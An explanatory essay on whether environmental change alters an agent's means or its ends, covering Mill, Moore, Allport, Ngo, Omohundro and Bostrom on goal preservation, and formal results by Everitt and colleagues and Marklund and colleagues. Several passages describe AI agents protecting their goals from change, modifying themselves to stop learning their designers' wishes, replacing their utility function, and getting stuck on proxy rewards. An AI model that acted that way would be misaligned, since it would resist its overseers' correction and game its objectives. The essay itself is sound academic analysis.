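# Instrumental and Terminal Values under Drift: Does a Changing Environment Alter Only the Means, or the Goals Themselves?

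## Means, ends and the ways a changing environment can act on them

A terminal value, or end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value, or means, is something an agent wants only because it believes that it leads to something else it wants. Philosophers have relied on this distinction since antiquity, and decision theorists and AI researchers now use it as well, mostly under the terms terminal and instrumental value. Fun is a common example of an end. If Anyone Builds It's *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* gives plastic as an example of a means, since humanity makes a great deal of it but not for the sake of making it. An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of something, including a person, a laboratory rat or a trained computer program.

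What agents pursue changes over time, often because their surroundings have changed. Value drift means any lasting change of this kind, in one agent or a whole population, whatever its cause. The term is deliberately broad, covering both agents that keep their ends but find new means to them and agents that come to want different things for their own sake. These two kinds of change can look the same from outside.

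### A question that separates ends from means

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the classic example of a man who exercises. Ask him why, and he will say he wants to keep his health. Ask why he wants health, and he will say that sickness is painful. Ask why he hates pain, and he can give no further reason. Hume allowed that the chain could be longer (the man needs health for his work, work brings money, and money buys pleasure), but it has to stop somewhere. Aristotle had given the reason some two thousand years earlier in *Nicomachean Ethics*: if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on for ever and our desire would be "empty and vain".

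A shorter version of the same inquiry is to ask whether you would still want something if it led to nothing else. If you would, it is an end; otherwise it is a means. This test works well for plastic but needs some care in other cases.

An end can be outweighed and still be an end. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines giving his sister penicillin to save her life. He wants her to live for her own sake, but he would withhold the drug if her recovery somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Many things are also both ends and means. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, counted health among them, and for such things the answer to the test question is "yes, but less".

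The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) discusses a harder case from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. People value some luxurious instruments, such as a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, for their own sake, but only if they are useful. If the owner were asked whether she would want a pan that could not fry, she may well say no. The test question would then wrongly class the pan as something she values only as a means.

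People are also bad at identifying their own ends. Gloor (2015) points out in *Means and Ends* that a means that reliably accompanies an end is easy to mistake for an end itself, and he suggests imagining a case where the two are separate. For example, someone who believes they value biodiversity for itself can imagine a rare species of rodent on which nothing else depends, and ask how much they would still care about it.

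All of this is about what agents want. Much of the philosophical literature is instead about what is good, and there the usual terms are "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". G. E. Moore, for instance, asked which things we would judge good if they existed in complete isolation. His test resembles the question above, but a miser can want money for its own sake even if money would fail Moore's test.

Some philosophers doubt that values can be sorted into means and ends at all. John Dewey held that the world changes constantly and that an end in one context is a means in another, so a timeless list of ends is a mistake. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is extrinsic, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he overreached. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* says only that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental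 ones. These doubts count most against a fixed, universal list. They leave room for a more modest factual claim, that some of a person's wants persist after everything they used to lead to has gone, while others do not. The question about drift requires little more than this claim.

### Ends and means in a formal model

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a standard notation from AI research to distinguish means from ends. At any moment the world is in some state, and the agent picks an action. A transition function gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's ends by assigning each state a number for how much the agent values it for its own sake. The agent's knowledge of means consists of its beliefs about the transition function. The value function gives the total future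 reward the agent can expect from a state, so it depends on both what the agent wants and how the world works.

Suppose a man runs for his health and dislikes every minute of it. An hour of running has negative reward for him but high value, because he believes it leads to years of health. A mere means can have high value and no reward. Because its value comes from the ends it serves, adding up the values of all the means does not give a sensible total. The alarm clock, the shoes and the run would each be credited with the same year of health, which is the double counting that LessWrong's *terminal vs instrumental* warns against.

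Yudkowsky gives the sister's survival in the penicillin case a utility of 1 (utility plays the role of reward here) and her death a utility of 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so her brother gives her the drug. If he believed the two chances were reversed, he would refuse to give it with equal determination, even though the utilities would be the same.

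In a model like this, a change in the environment is a change in the transition function, and it affects the agent's choices through the agent's beliefs. If the agent is slow to update those beliefs, its behaviour will also be slow to adjust.

An observer has a different difficulty because he sees only choices, and choices follow value. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant records the choice. She may prefer the taste, or she may hate it and want to stay healthy. If her reason is taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if it is health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that mistakes her reason is using a proxy reward function, which stands in for the true one and may reward means as if they were ends.

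### One runner, five readings

Suppose the runner has run every morning for years for the sake of his health, and a doctor tells him that his knees are worn and that running harms him. What he does next can be interpreted in five ways.

He may take up swimming as a new means to the same end. People make such changes all the time without noticing. In Yudkowsky's example, someone about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate hears that an earthquake has destroyed the stock and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

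He may stop running, take no other exercise and spend the hour with his children. If he now cares less about health relative to other ends he already had, his weights have changed. But he could also do this with exactly his old weights. If swimming bores him and the pool is an hour away, staying healthy takes more time and effort than before, and he may settle for less health, much as a coffee lover drinks less coffee when the price doubles. His weights have changed only if he gives up more health than the added time and effort explain. Whether to call that a change of ends is partly a matter of definition, because the numbers in the reward function are different but no want has appeared or vanished.

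He may believe the doctor and keep running anyway, because he has come to love it. Running is then an acquired end, something he first wanted as a means, or not at all, and now wants for its own sake. Mill's model for this was the love of money. Coins are originally no more desirable than shiny pebbles, but people come to want them for themselves through long association with the things they buy. The desire to possess money can even grow while the desires for what it would buy decline, whereas someone who wanted money only as a means would want less of it as he wanted to buy less. But Mill thought that lovers of money still desire happiness, and that money has become part of what their happiness consists of. On that description, their end is the same and only its contents have changed, so some disputes over whether ends can change will depend on how broadly the disputants name those ends.

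The runner may keep running out of habit, which is behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. His alarm rings, he sees his shoes by the door, and he is in the park before he has thought about his knees. Mill distinguished habit from desire. He observed that people continue out of habit what they began from some motive, sometimes against their own deliberate preference. Such a runner need not love running and might welcome help in stopping.

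Or he may keep running because he thinks the doctor is wrong. He wants health as much as ever and still believes running is the way to get it, but that belief is out of date because his knees have changed.

A neighbour who watches a man with bad knees run every morning cannot tell, however long he watches, whether the man loves running, runs from habit, or runs for his health because he distrusts his doctor. A change of circumstances might help. If a scan showed conclusively that running was damaging his knees, the man would stop if he ran only for his health but continue if he loved running. This situation is a distinguishing environment, meaning one in which agents with different candidate ends would act differently.

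The scan doesn't show whether he runs out of love or habit, since either would keep him running. Moving him to another town, with no familiar route and no shoes by the door, would be a better test. If he loves running, he will presumably soon find a new place to do it, while a habit is likely to fade once its triggers are gone. Laboratory researchers look for habit more directly with a devaluation test, in which they make an outcome unwanted and observe whether the agent still does what used to produce it.

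More than one reading will often fit a real runner, and one can lead to another. A man who has come to love running has a motive to doubt the doctor, so his disbelief may be as much a result of the new end as a rival explanation.

### One agent and many

A population's average values can change because its membership changes, even if no individual's values do. This is a composition effect. Suppose that a running club has a hundred members, fifty of whom run for their health and fifty for love of running. All of them hear that running can damage the knees, and the fifty who ran for their health leave to swim instead. A survey would have found that half of the club valued running for its own sake before the news and that all of it did afterwards, although nobody had acquired a new end.

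Selection is one cause of such effects. It changes a population when bearers of some traits leave more copies, survive longer or attract more imitators. The standard large-scale example is human nature. Friendship, status and curiosity helped human ancestors leave descendants, and the descendants want these things for their own sake without having genetic fitness as a goal. The Alignment Forum entry describes this as means that became ends. Taken literally, that is misleading, because no ancestor started with genetic fitness as a goal and later lost it. Creatures with somewhat different wants replaced one another over many generations.

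Cultural transmission is the passing on of values and practices through teaching and imitation rather than genes. It can happen within a single lifetime and change individuals as well as population averages. A child whose parents run for their health may take up running without ever hearing the reason for it. People sometimes pick up social rules in the same way. A rule they come to follow for its own sake, even where nobody would punish them for breaking it, is an internalised norm.

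### Two theses

One account of value drift holds that a changing environment alters only means. Agents learn, prices shift, mistaken beliefs linger and habits outlast their use, but what agents want for its own sake does not change. On this account, when ends seem to have changed, an observer has mistaken a means for an end or a habit for a desire, or has compared two populations made up of different people.

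The rival account holds that the environment eventually changes ends too. It says that agents come to want things for their own sake after pursuing them long enough as means, or because their teachers and companions prize them, and that selection can fill a population with ends that its earlier members did not have. The first account may be true of individuals and the rival one of populations, since selection could replace a population's ends while each member kept the same ends for life.

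Neither account can be assumed correct. Yudkowsky assumes "a fixed utility function" when he shows that instrumental values change with beliefs. His argument shows how an agent with constant ends would respond to new information, but it leaves open whether any actual agent has constant ends. If a man keeps running on bad knees, that is only weak evidence that running has become an end in itself, because habit or not believing his doctor would also have kept him running. Someone who believes the doctor, has lost the old routine, and still goes running would be much stronger evidence.

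## Arguments over whether ends can change at all

The main theoretical support for the claim that a changing environment alters only means comes from AI researchers who worry about programs that could rewrite their own goals. Such a program could judge a change to its goals only by the goals it already had. Most changes would look bad by that standard, because a later version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones.

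### Why a rational agent would keep its ends

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One drive is to keep their goals intact. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would later work against what it now wants. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to protect its utility function, the formal statement of its goals.

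The argument assumes an agent with definite goals, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only where a competitor is already exploiting them. A program able to inspect and improve itself would also remove flaws that nobody had yet exploited. In the limit, it would behave as though it were maximising a single utility function. Omohundro allowed that the first such systems might have goals that were only implicit in their algorithms, which they would then try to make explicit. His claim about goal preservation is therefore strongest for an agent that has already removed its inconsistencies and made its goals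 explicit, and probably weaker for most people.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the same tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals (his term for ends) if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to keep them. He restricted the argument to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. He also thought that keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals survives.

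This is nearly the same as the first account of drift, in which means are flexible and ends are fixed. But an agent can have a reason to resist a change and still be unable to prevent it. The book-loving agent would reject the arsonist's suggestion, but the mutation could still change its ends. The runner who came to love running never faced a choice about whether to love it. The argument therefore covers, at most, changes that an agent foresees and can stop. Some theorists make a separate claim about populations, that selection does not change the ends of far-sighted agents, and that claim needs its own models.

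### Three ways to score the future

Whether an agent chooses to change its own goals depends on how it evaluates a future in which those goals are different. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers three ways of evaluating that future and proves that only one makes an agent keep its goals.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent acts on the world at each time step and then receives an observation. The action also selects the agent's utility function for the next step, and the agent can always keep its current one. A utility function assigns each history so far a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over the future, multiplying by a discount factor γ (less than 1) for each step of delay, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). The agent can make any modification at any time. No real agent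 has so much freedom, but if an agent with unlimited opportunities to change its goals declines to do so, one with fewer opportunities should decline too.

Their example is a program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets one command replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it sends the command depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and on who it expects will choose the moves.

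A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. If it switches to a utility function that always gives 1, every later step gets the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues prove that making this switch at every step is optimal for such an agent, whatever its original utility function.

An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if its present self would keep choosing the moves. It doesn't account for the command's effect on its play, so it rates sending the command and not sending it as equally good, and it may wreck its own goals by accident. Designers tend to build agents like this when they picture the agent as outside the world that its actions affect.

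A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the altered self will choose the moves. That self would get maximum utility from any move, so it would have no reason to play well and would lose games. Losing is bad under the present utility function, so the agent does not use the command.

To illustrate the difference, suppose γ is 0.9 and the program earns an average of 0.5 per step while it is trying to win and 0.1 once it stops trying.

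| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Who it expects to choose the moves | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it changes its goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either self (the result is the same) | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its altered self | 5 | 1 |

The proof for the realistic agent starts by supposing that an action would install a successor that behaves worse, by the present utility function, after at least one possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, the action's expected utility is strictly lower than if the agent had left itself in charge, so it will choose some other action. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so each successor that the agent actually creates goes on serving the original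 utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to compute faster, and a successor might have terrible plans for what to do after moves that it never makes.

Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, because he thought it would be odd to make the effort for nothing. Everitt and colleagues point out that under this rule even an ignorant agent stays as it is, because it does nothing when its options are tied. They dropped the rule and showed that a realistic agent is safe however it breaks ties.

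They also call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since such an agent maximises expected original utility by definition. The result is useful mainly for its contrast with the other two agents. The hedonistic agent plans ahead and maximises without error, yet it abandons its goal at the first opportunity. So being rational, in the sense of maximising something, does not by itself protect an agent's ends. The agent must also foresee how a change would affect its later choices, and judge those choices by what it wants now.

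Whether any actual agent meets both conditions is an empirical question, and people often seem not to. A man who takes up gambling because he expects to enjoy it once he is hooked reasons like the hedonistic agent. A runner who never considered that years of running might make him love it resembles the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that building agents around reward at each step, as in reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it), can give them the hedonistic agent's incentive.

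The theorem also doesn't cover changes imposed from outside, because in the model only the agent can alter its utility function. It doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that it appears to be winning. Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification. A policy in this model is a complete rule for what to do after any history, so a program that learns better openings is still following the rule it started with.

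The theorem has an odd consequence for an agent whose designers meant its utility function to shift as it learned more about what they wanted. If the agent evaluates the future realistically, it will expect its later versions to serve later goals, so it will want to modify itself to stop learning this way. It would then keep whatever ends it had when it understood its situation.

### Ends that recommend their own replacement

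An agent that judges a change of ends by its present ends may still accept it. Bostrom listed four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal.

In a changing environment, the most important reason for an agent to change its final goals is social signalling. If others can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with one that would break its word whenever it benefited from doing so. Such an agent could gain by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting its partners verify the change. Omohundro's talk describes a harsher version, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an agent adds to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then shows potential attackers the change.

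Others may also have preferences about an agent's goals, and the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. The agent may also have preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become someone motivated by compassion. Finally, storing part of a utility function may take more resources than it is worth, so an agent may do better to delete detailed preferences about situations it will almost certainly never meet. Omohundro mentioned this too, although he thought it unlikely to matter much.

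These cases are compatible with the theorem because Everitt and colleagues' assumptions exclude them. In their model, neither the agent's observations nor its utility can depend on which utility function it has. This is reasonable for a program whose internals nobody can see, but it fails for a trader whose customers can tell whether he is honest, because what happens to him depends on his ends as well as his actions.

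So even an ideally rational agent can have reason to change its ends because of its surroundings. An agent living alone has nobody to reassure and can treat honesty purely as a means. If it then joins partners who can read its goals, it may have good reason to make honesty an end. If it is later alone again, it will already value honesty for its own sake and may not want to change back.

Bostrom also conceded that people often seem happy to let their "final goals and values drift". He suggested that this may often be because they don't know exactly what their goals are, so part of what looks like change is self-discovery. But he didn't think this explained every case. Someone may decide to have a child expecting to value the child for its own sake, even though they don't yet particularly care about this future child or even like children. Perhaps they already want to become a person who cares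 about someone in that way, or they want the experiences and social role of a parent, and the change of goals comes with those.

In each explanation, an older end gives a person reason to adopt the new one, but the new end need not keep depending on it. A parent whose love for a child began with an interest in the social role of parenthood may lose all of that interest and still love the child as much as before.

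### Mill's miser and Moore's objection

Mill described the love of money as an end that people acquire through association, without choosing it. He gave the same account of virtue. He claimed that people originally desired virtue only because it leads to pleasure and, above all, protects from pain, yet some come to love it for its own sake, even when it brings none of its usual benefits. Money is a clearer example than power or fame because it lacks the immediate pleasure that each of those carries. The desire for money itself must therefore come from somewhere else.

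Mill held that people desire nothing except happiness. He explained the miser, who wants money for its own sake, by counting money, like virtue, as a part of happiness. He compared both to music, because people who love music don't want it as a means to some separate thing called happiness.

G. E. Moore dismissed Mill's claim that money can become part of happiness as "contemptible nonsense" in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore objected that pleasure is a feeling in someone's mind, and coins, being pieces of metal, cannot be part of a feeling. He thought Mill had contradicted himself by saying both that money is only a means and that people desire it in itself. To avoid the contradiction, Moore argued, Mill had treated a means to an end as part of that end, and so had destroyed the distinction on which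 his own theory rested.

Mill did not contradict himself, because he was describing a change over time. He wrote that money was first a means to the miser's happiness and has *come to be* an ingredient of it. A person can consistently want money only for what it buys when they are twenty and for itself when they are sixty.

Moore's point about the coins is harder to answer. Mill might say that the pleasure of possessing money, rather than the coins themselves, is part of happiness, and he did write that the miser is or expects to be happy "by its mere possession". But if the miser wants that pleasure, money is still a means to it and hasn't become an end. Mill could also appeal to his claim that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one phenomenon. The pleasure would then not be a further result that the coins produce. This answers Moore, but "happiness" now covers whatever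 a person desires for its own sake. The claim that people desire only happiness would no longer rule anything out, including a complete change in what they want.

Moore was attacking Mill's hedonism, and in this passage he never denies that misers exist. The remaining dispute is over how to describe them, and the notation of rewards and transitions makes the two options clear. If reward attaches to feelings, the miser's reward function has stayed the same, but coins now produce pleasure in him. This description keeps his end fixed by counting his psychology as part of the environment and the change in it as a change of means. If reward attaches to states of the world, his reward function has changed, because having coins used to carry no reward and now carries some.

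There is a way to choose between the two, at least in imagination. Tell the miser that tonight a thief will swap his hoard for perfect counterfeits and that a drug will then erase all memory of the warning. If he wants only the feeling of owning money, he loses nothing and has no reason to object. If he wants the money, he does. A miser who objected would be hard to describe as someone whose only end is a pleasant feeling. (He must have no plans to spend the money, or he would object on that ground.)

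Mill also accepted that a person of settled character can carry out a purpose after most of the pleasure in it has gone, and that we often desire a thing only because we are in the habit of willing it. So habit can create desire, and observers can also mistake habit for desire. A man might start running for his health, keep going from habit, and come to want the run because it is what he does every morning. Mill thought good habits were worth cultivating deliberately because other people need to be able to rely on us, which is close to Bostrom's reason for adopting honesty as a final goal.

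### Allport's independent motives

The American psychologist Gordon Allport accepted Mill's observation but rejected the idea of a single ultimate end. In 1937 he argued against theories that traced everything an adult wants to a few instincts or infantile wishes. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then operate independently of them, much as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He called this the functional autonomy of motives.

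One of his examples was a former sailor who longs for the sea. The man may have learned to love it while struggling to earn a living, but he is now perhaps a wealthy banker. This is a better case than the miser because the sailor's wealth now meets the original need, and going to sea would do nothing for it. Another was a workman who still feels compelled to do careful work, though his security and other people's praise no longer depend on it.

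Neither example proves that the man acquired a new end. The banker may miss his youth or the company, and want the sea only as a way back to them. The workman may be acting from habit. The term "functional autonomy" doesn't settle this, because a motive can be independent of its origin whether or not the person wants the outcome. Allport later distinguished persistent routines and addictions from the persistent interests and values that make up a person's sense of self. His theory also did little to specify which motives would become independent, which makes it hard to test with anecdotes. Experiments that cut the link between an activity and its original payoff would test it better.

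### Whether there is a line to cross

All these arguments assume that a want is a means, an end, or some definite mixture of the two. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts this and compares goals with genes. Genes that help an organism reproduce might be called "instrumental", and any that the others exist to pass on would be "terminal", but there are no terminal genes. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, hardly ever change because they came first and so many later genes came to depend on them that replacing them would break too much. Calling the chlorophyll genes terminal would still yield correct predictions, because other genes do evolve in ways that help to pass them on.

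Ngo thinks that human values developed in a similar way. We start with some early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. We could then describe a person completely by saying which goals have power over which others and how easily each could be replaced, without a special class of ends. On this view, acquiring means is also a way of acquiring values, and whether drift has altered means or ends need not have a sharp answer.

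Critics of the comparison reasonably reply that instrumental wants depend on beliefs and terminal wants do not. Someone who eats spinach only because she thinks it healthy will lose interest if she learns that it isn't, but someone who loves chocolate will go on wanting it after learning that it is bad for her. A want that rests on a false belief is also mistaken in a way that a liking for chocolate cannot be.

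This reply also shows what is missing when goals are described by how replaceable they are. A want can be hard to replace because a great deal depends on it, even if no one wants its object for itself. Most people would fight hard to keep their money because they need it for nearly everything else they want. If shops began to give everything away and people were sure this would last, most of them would presumably soon stop caring about money, but Mill's miser would not. Before the change, both might have defended their savings with equal determination. The comparison with genes leaves out this difference, although Ngo could fairly answer that many real wants fall somewhere between the two, fading slowly and never quite disappearing.

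A rival comparison is with a growing company. The founders hire staff to help them, and those staff hire others, until there are six layers of management. Staff who stop being useful usually have to go, but some become hard to dismiss, and the founders lose some control over their own organisation. Subgoals may become entrenched in the same way, and old goals may fade or be displaced. This comparison keeps the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals and explains how an instrumental goal might take over the role of a terminal one.

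It also revives the argument for goal preservation. If the founders could press a button that kept their staff loyal to the company's original purpose forever, with no downside, they would surely press it. Ngo answers that no such button exists. A mind cannot create a goal without making it to some extent terminal, just as founders cannot hire people without giving them some influence over the company.

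The claim seems too strong in general, because people carry out small plans all the time without coming to value the steps for their own sake. A woman who walks to the shop for milk does not come to love the walk. The claim could hold for large plans only if a mind could not manage some part of them by working back from the original goal. A limited mind does have this problem, since it can't recheck every strategy against its purpose and has to follow some without checking. The idealised agent of Everitt and colleagues has unlimited time to check, so it doesn't have this problem. Ngo may therefore be right about people, and Bostrom may be right about what agents would approach if they became more and more rational.

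Everyday experience counts against both Ngo and Mill. Many people do a job for decades purely for the pay and never come to love it, and people also fall in love with things the first time they try them, before those things have served any other purpose. Long use as a means is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for something to become an end. Mill could say that a dull job, unlike coins, brings tiredness and boredom, and that these associations cancel the pleasant ones. He may be right, but unless he can say beforehand which associations will be stronger, his theory can explain any outcome after the fact.

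### Ends that turn into means

Movement in the other direction, from end to means, has attracted less attention. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about welfare. For someone on this path, honesty can change from an end into a means. She might at first refuse to lie simply because she thinks lying is wrong, then decide that lies were only ever bad because they hurt people, and begin to tell harmless ones.

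Ngo finds the same pattern in moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to five basic concerns, one of which is caring for others and avoiding harm. He says many Westerners have come to put this concern first and treat the other four as instrumental to it. They are therefore less likely than other people to condemn acts that offend without harming anyone, such as eating the dead with their prior consent. But a difference between groups doesn't show that anyone's values changed, since these Westerners may have grown up without ever caring about the other four for their own sake. Supporting Ngo's interpretation would require evidence about the same people before and after the supposed change.

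On his account, two pressures decide how far the process goes. One is towards simplicity, and the other, which he calls conservatism, is towards preserving the agent's existing values and goals. Conservatism is therefore a form of goal preservation that can be stronger or weaker. People seem to feel the pressure towards simplicity mostly in morals, and hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from a single principle. He expects that AI systems may systematise their values less than people do.

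Values can also narrow. Ngo imagines an AI system that has learned to value acquiring resources in general and is then trained further in settings where money is the only resource. There, the two goals never call for different actions, so they earn exactly the same reward. If acquiring money is the simpler goal, the system may end up with that one alone. Ngo suggests that something similar happens to people who set out to do good in general and gradually come to care mainly about one cause.

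An agent may have no reason to simplify its values. When two values conflict, it can follow whichever is stronger at the time, as people constantly do, without merging them. Thinking on a larger scale doesn't require new ends either. A politician who loved only two people might work to improve the whole economy for their sake, and the economy would remain a means to him as long as he remembered why he cared about it. If he forgot, improving it would become an acquired end of the familiar kind.

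Ngo's best answer is that existing values are often too vague to settle a new case, which also affects the argument for goal preservation. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes a utility function that assigns a number to every possible history, so the agent can always judge a proposed change by its current goals. People's values have gaps, and new circumstances expose them. Someone who has always thought theft wrong in itself may encounter digital copying, which takes a work without depriving its owner of it. She might decide that theft is wrong because of the loss, or because it disregards the owner's wishes. Her old value is compatible with both answers, so it gives her no reason to resist either. Another person who started with the same value could choose the other answer, and the two would then disagree about which acts are wrong in themselves.

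## Telling an end from a means by behaviour: the formal results

An observer who suspects that an agent has acquired a new end usually has only its behaviour as evidence, and behaviour follows value rather than reward. AI researchers have proved several results about when an observer can distinguish the two. An observer generally can't do so by watching the agent in a single stable environment, but often can if the environment changes and the agent chooses well.

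### A new end that stays hidden

Marklund and colleagues give an example with only three states. A gold prospector can stand in for their unnamed agent. On most days he waits in town for a claim to come free, which happens with probability ε each day. These days are worth 0 to him. When a claim comes free, he goes out and digs, which he dislikes, so each day of digging is worth −1. The day after he starts, he can sell his gold, which is worth M, but selling ends the claim and sends him back to town. He can also keep digging for as long as he likes and never sell.

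Say M is 20 and ε is 1/15. He then waits 15 days on average, digs for one day and sells on the next, so a round takes 17 days and brings 19, or about 1.12 per day. Waiting forever would bring nothing and digging forever would lose 1 per day, so he should keep repeating the round.

Now suppose that he has come to like digging, and a day of it is worth b to him instead of −1. Selling brings M, but it keeps him away from the claim for 1/ε + 1 days on average, one of them selling and the rest waiting. Digging for ever is therefore the better plan once b exceeds M/(1/ε + 1), or Mε/(1 + ε). This threshold is calculated from the model and agrees with a general condition that Marklund and colleagues prove. It is 1.25 when ε is 1/15 and about 0.65 when ε is 1/30.

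A prospector with b = 1 falls between the two thresholds:

| Chance per day of a free claim | Going round, by his original rewards | Going round, with b = 1 | Digging for ever, with b = 1 | What he does with b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/15 | 1.12 per day | 1.24 per day | 1 per day | Goes round |
| 1/30 | 0.59 per day | 0.66 per day | 1 per day | Digs for ever |

While claims come free about every 15 days, he behaves exactly as he would if he still hated digging. When they come free half as often, he stops selling gold altogether. He then gets −1 per day by his original rewards, although he could still get 0.59.

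The prospector's b was already 1 before the shortage of claims, so the shortage only revealed the prospector's new end. An observer might wrongly conclude that the shortage had changed what the prospector wanted. The time when behaviour changes can therefore be a poor guide to when ends changed, and the two changes can have different causes.

False beliefs can hide the new end even longer. The prospector switches only when he thinks the average wait is more than 19 days. If he hasn't noticed that claims have become rarer, he will go on selling as before, so an observer who checks too early will see no sign of the new end.

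### Small errors with large effects

Marklund and colleagues were concerned with AI systems whose reward functions come out slightly wrong. They say that a reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from a choice of units and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward function, V is the value function and β is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the agent treats value as though it were reward.

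In the prospector's world, digging has the lowest reward of the three, but its value is nearly as high as that of selling because it leads straight to a sale. Relative to a day in town, and with ε at 1/15, digging has a value of about 16.8 and selling about 18.9. Mixing in a little value therefore raises the reward for digging a lot. With β at 0.1, the mixed reward is about 0.78 for digging and 19.9 for selling. An agent with these rewards still goes round when ε is 1/15, but it digs for ever when ε falls to 1/30. If β is above roughly 0.13, it digs for ever even before the change.

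Their first theorem is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, will keep the agent at the means if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², which are much stricter bounds than the example needs. The agent gets stuck because, in this world, it cannot return to the end often and can remain at a means that has high value but a reward well below average.

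Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in a program that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The program's reward function, learned from human judgements, gave some credit for being near the goal, and the program stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues caution that a real learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. The theorem shows why such a program might get stuck, but not how often this will happen outside the three-state world.

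### How a learner mistakes value for reward

Designers often learn a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. The usual method assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider what they expect to happen after the clip ends, so they model a person's score for a clip as its total reward plus the value of its final state.

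Suppose two one-step clips both begin in town. In one the prospector reaches a claim, and in the other he is still in town. The reward for the starting day is the same in both, so it cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two final states. The learner doesn't model value, so it records this as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε at 1/15, an agent trained on this learned reward will stay at the means whenever M exceeds about 1.08. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

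The obvious remedy is to give the learner a notion of value. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) fits a reward function and a value function to people's choices, without requiring the value function to be accurate. In its example, a robot searches a grid for treasure. A person who wrongly believes that leaving by the left edge brings the robot back on the right may prefer a path that heads left, away from the treasure. A learner that assumes she knows the true layout will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge for its own sake. A learner that fits value separately can attribute her preference to her belief about the layout. It can also learn that a chess player who keeps capturing queens wants only to win.

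The method provably works for anyone whose preferences over whole futures fit some reward function, and who judges a clip by imagining how it would continue under one consistent picture of the world, even if that picture is wrong. In simulations, it also recovered the reward function from choices based on false beliefs.

This looks as if it contradicts the claim that one environment is not enough. The difference lies in the kind of choice. A prospector deciding what to do tomorrow chooses between actions that lead to different places, so value always enters into it. But someone could ask him to compare two imagined stretches of four days that end in the same place:

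- town, digging, digging, selling
- town, town, digging, selling

The two options differ only in whether he spends one day digging or in town, and he expects the same things to happen afterwards either way. He will choose the day in town if he dislikes digging, and the day of digging if he has come to like it. This works even if no claim becomes rarer.

Asking such questions is an easier alternative to changing the environment, but the subject must be able to understand them and answer accurately. A rat can't do this, and people are often wrong about why they want things. For example, a man who has come to love digging may sincerely say he does it for the money.

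### Rewards that never change the best plan

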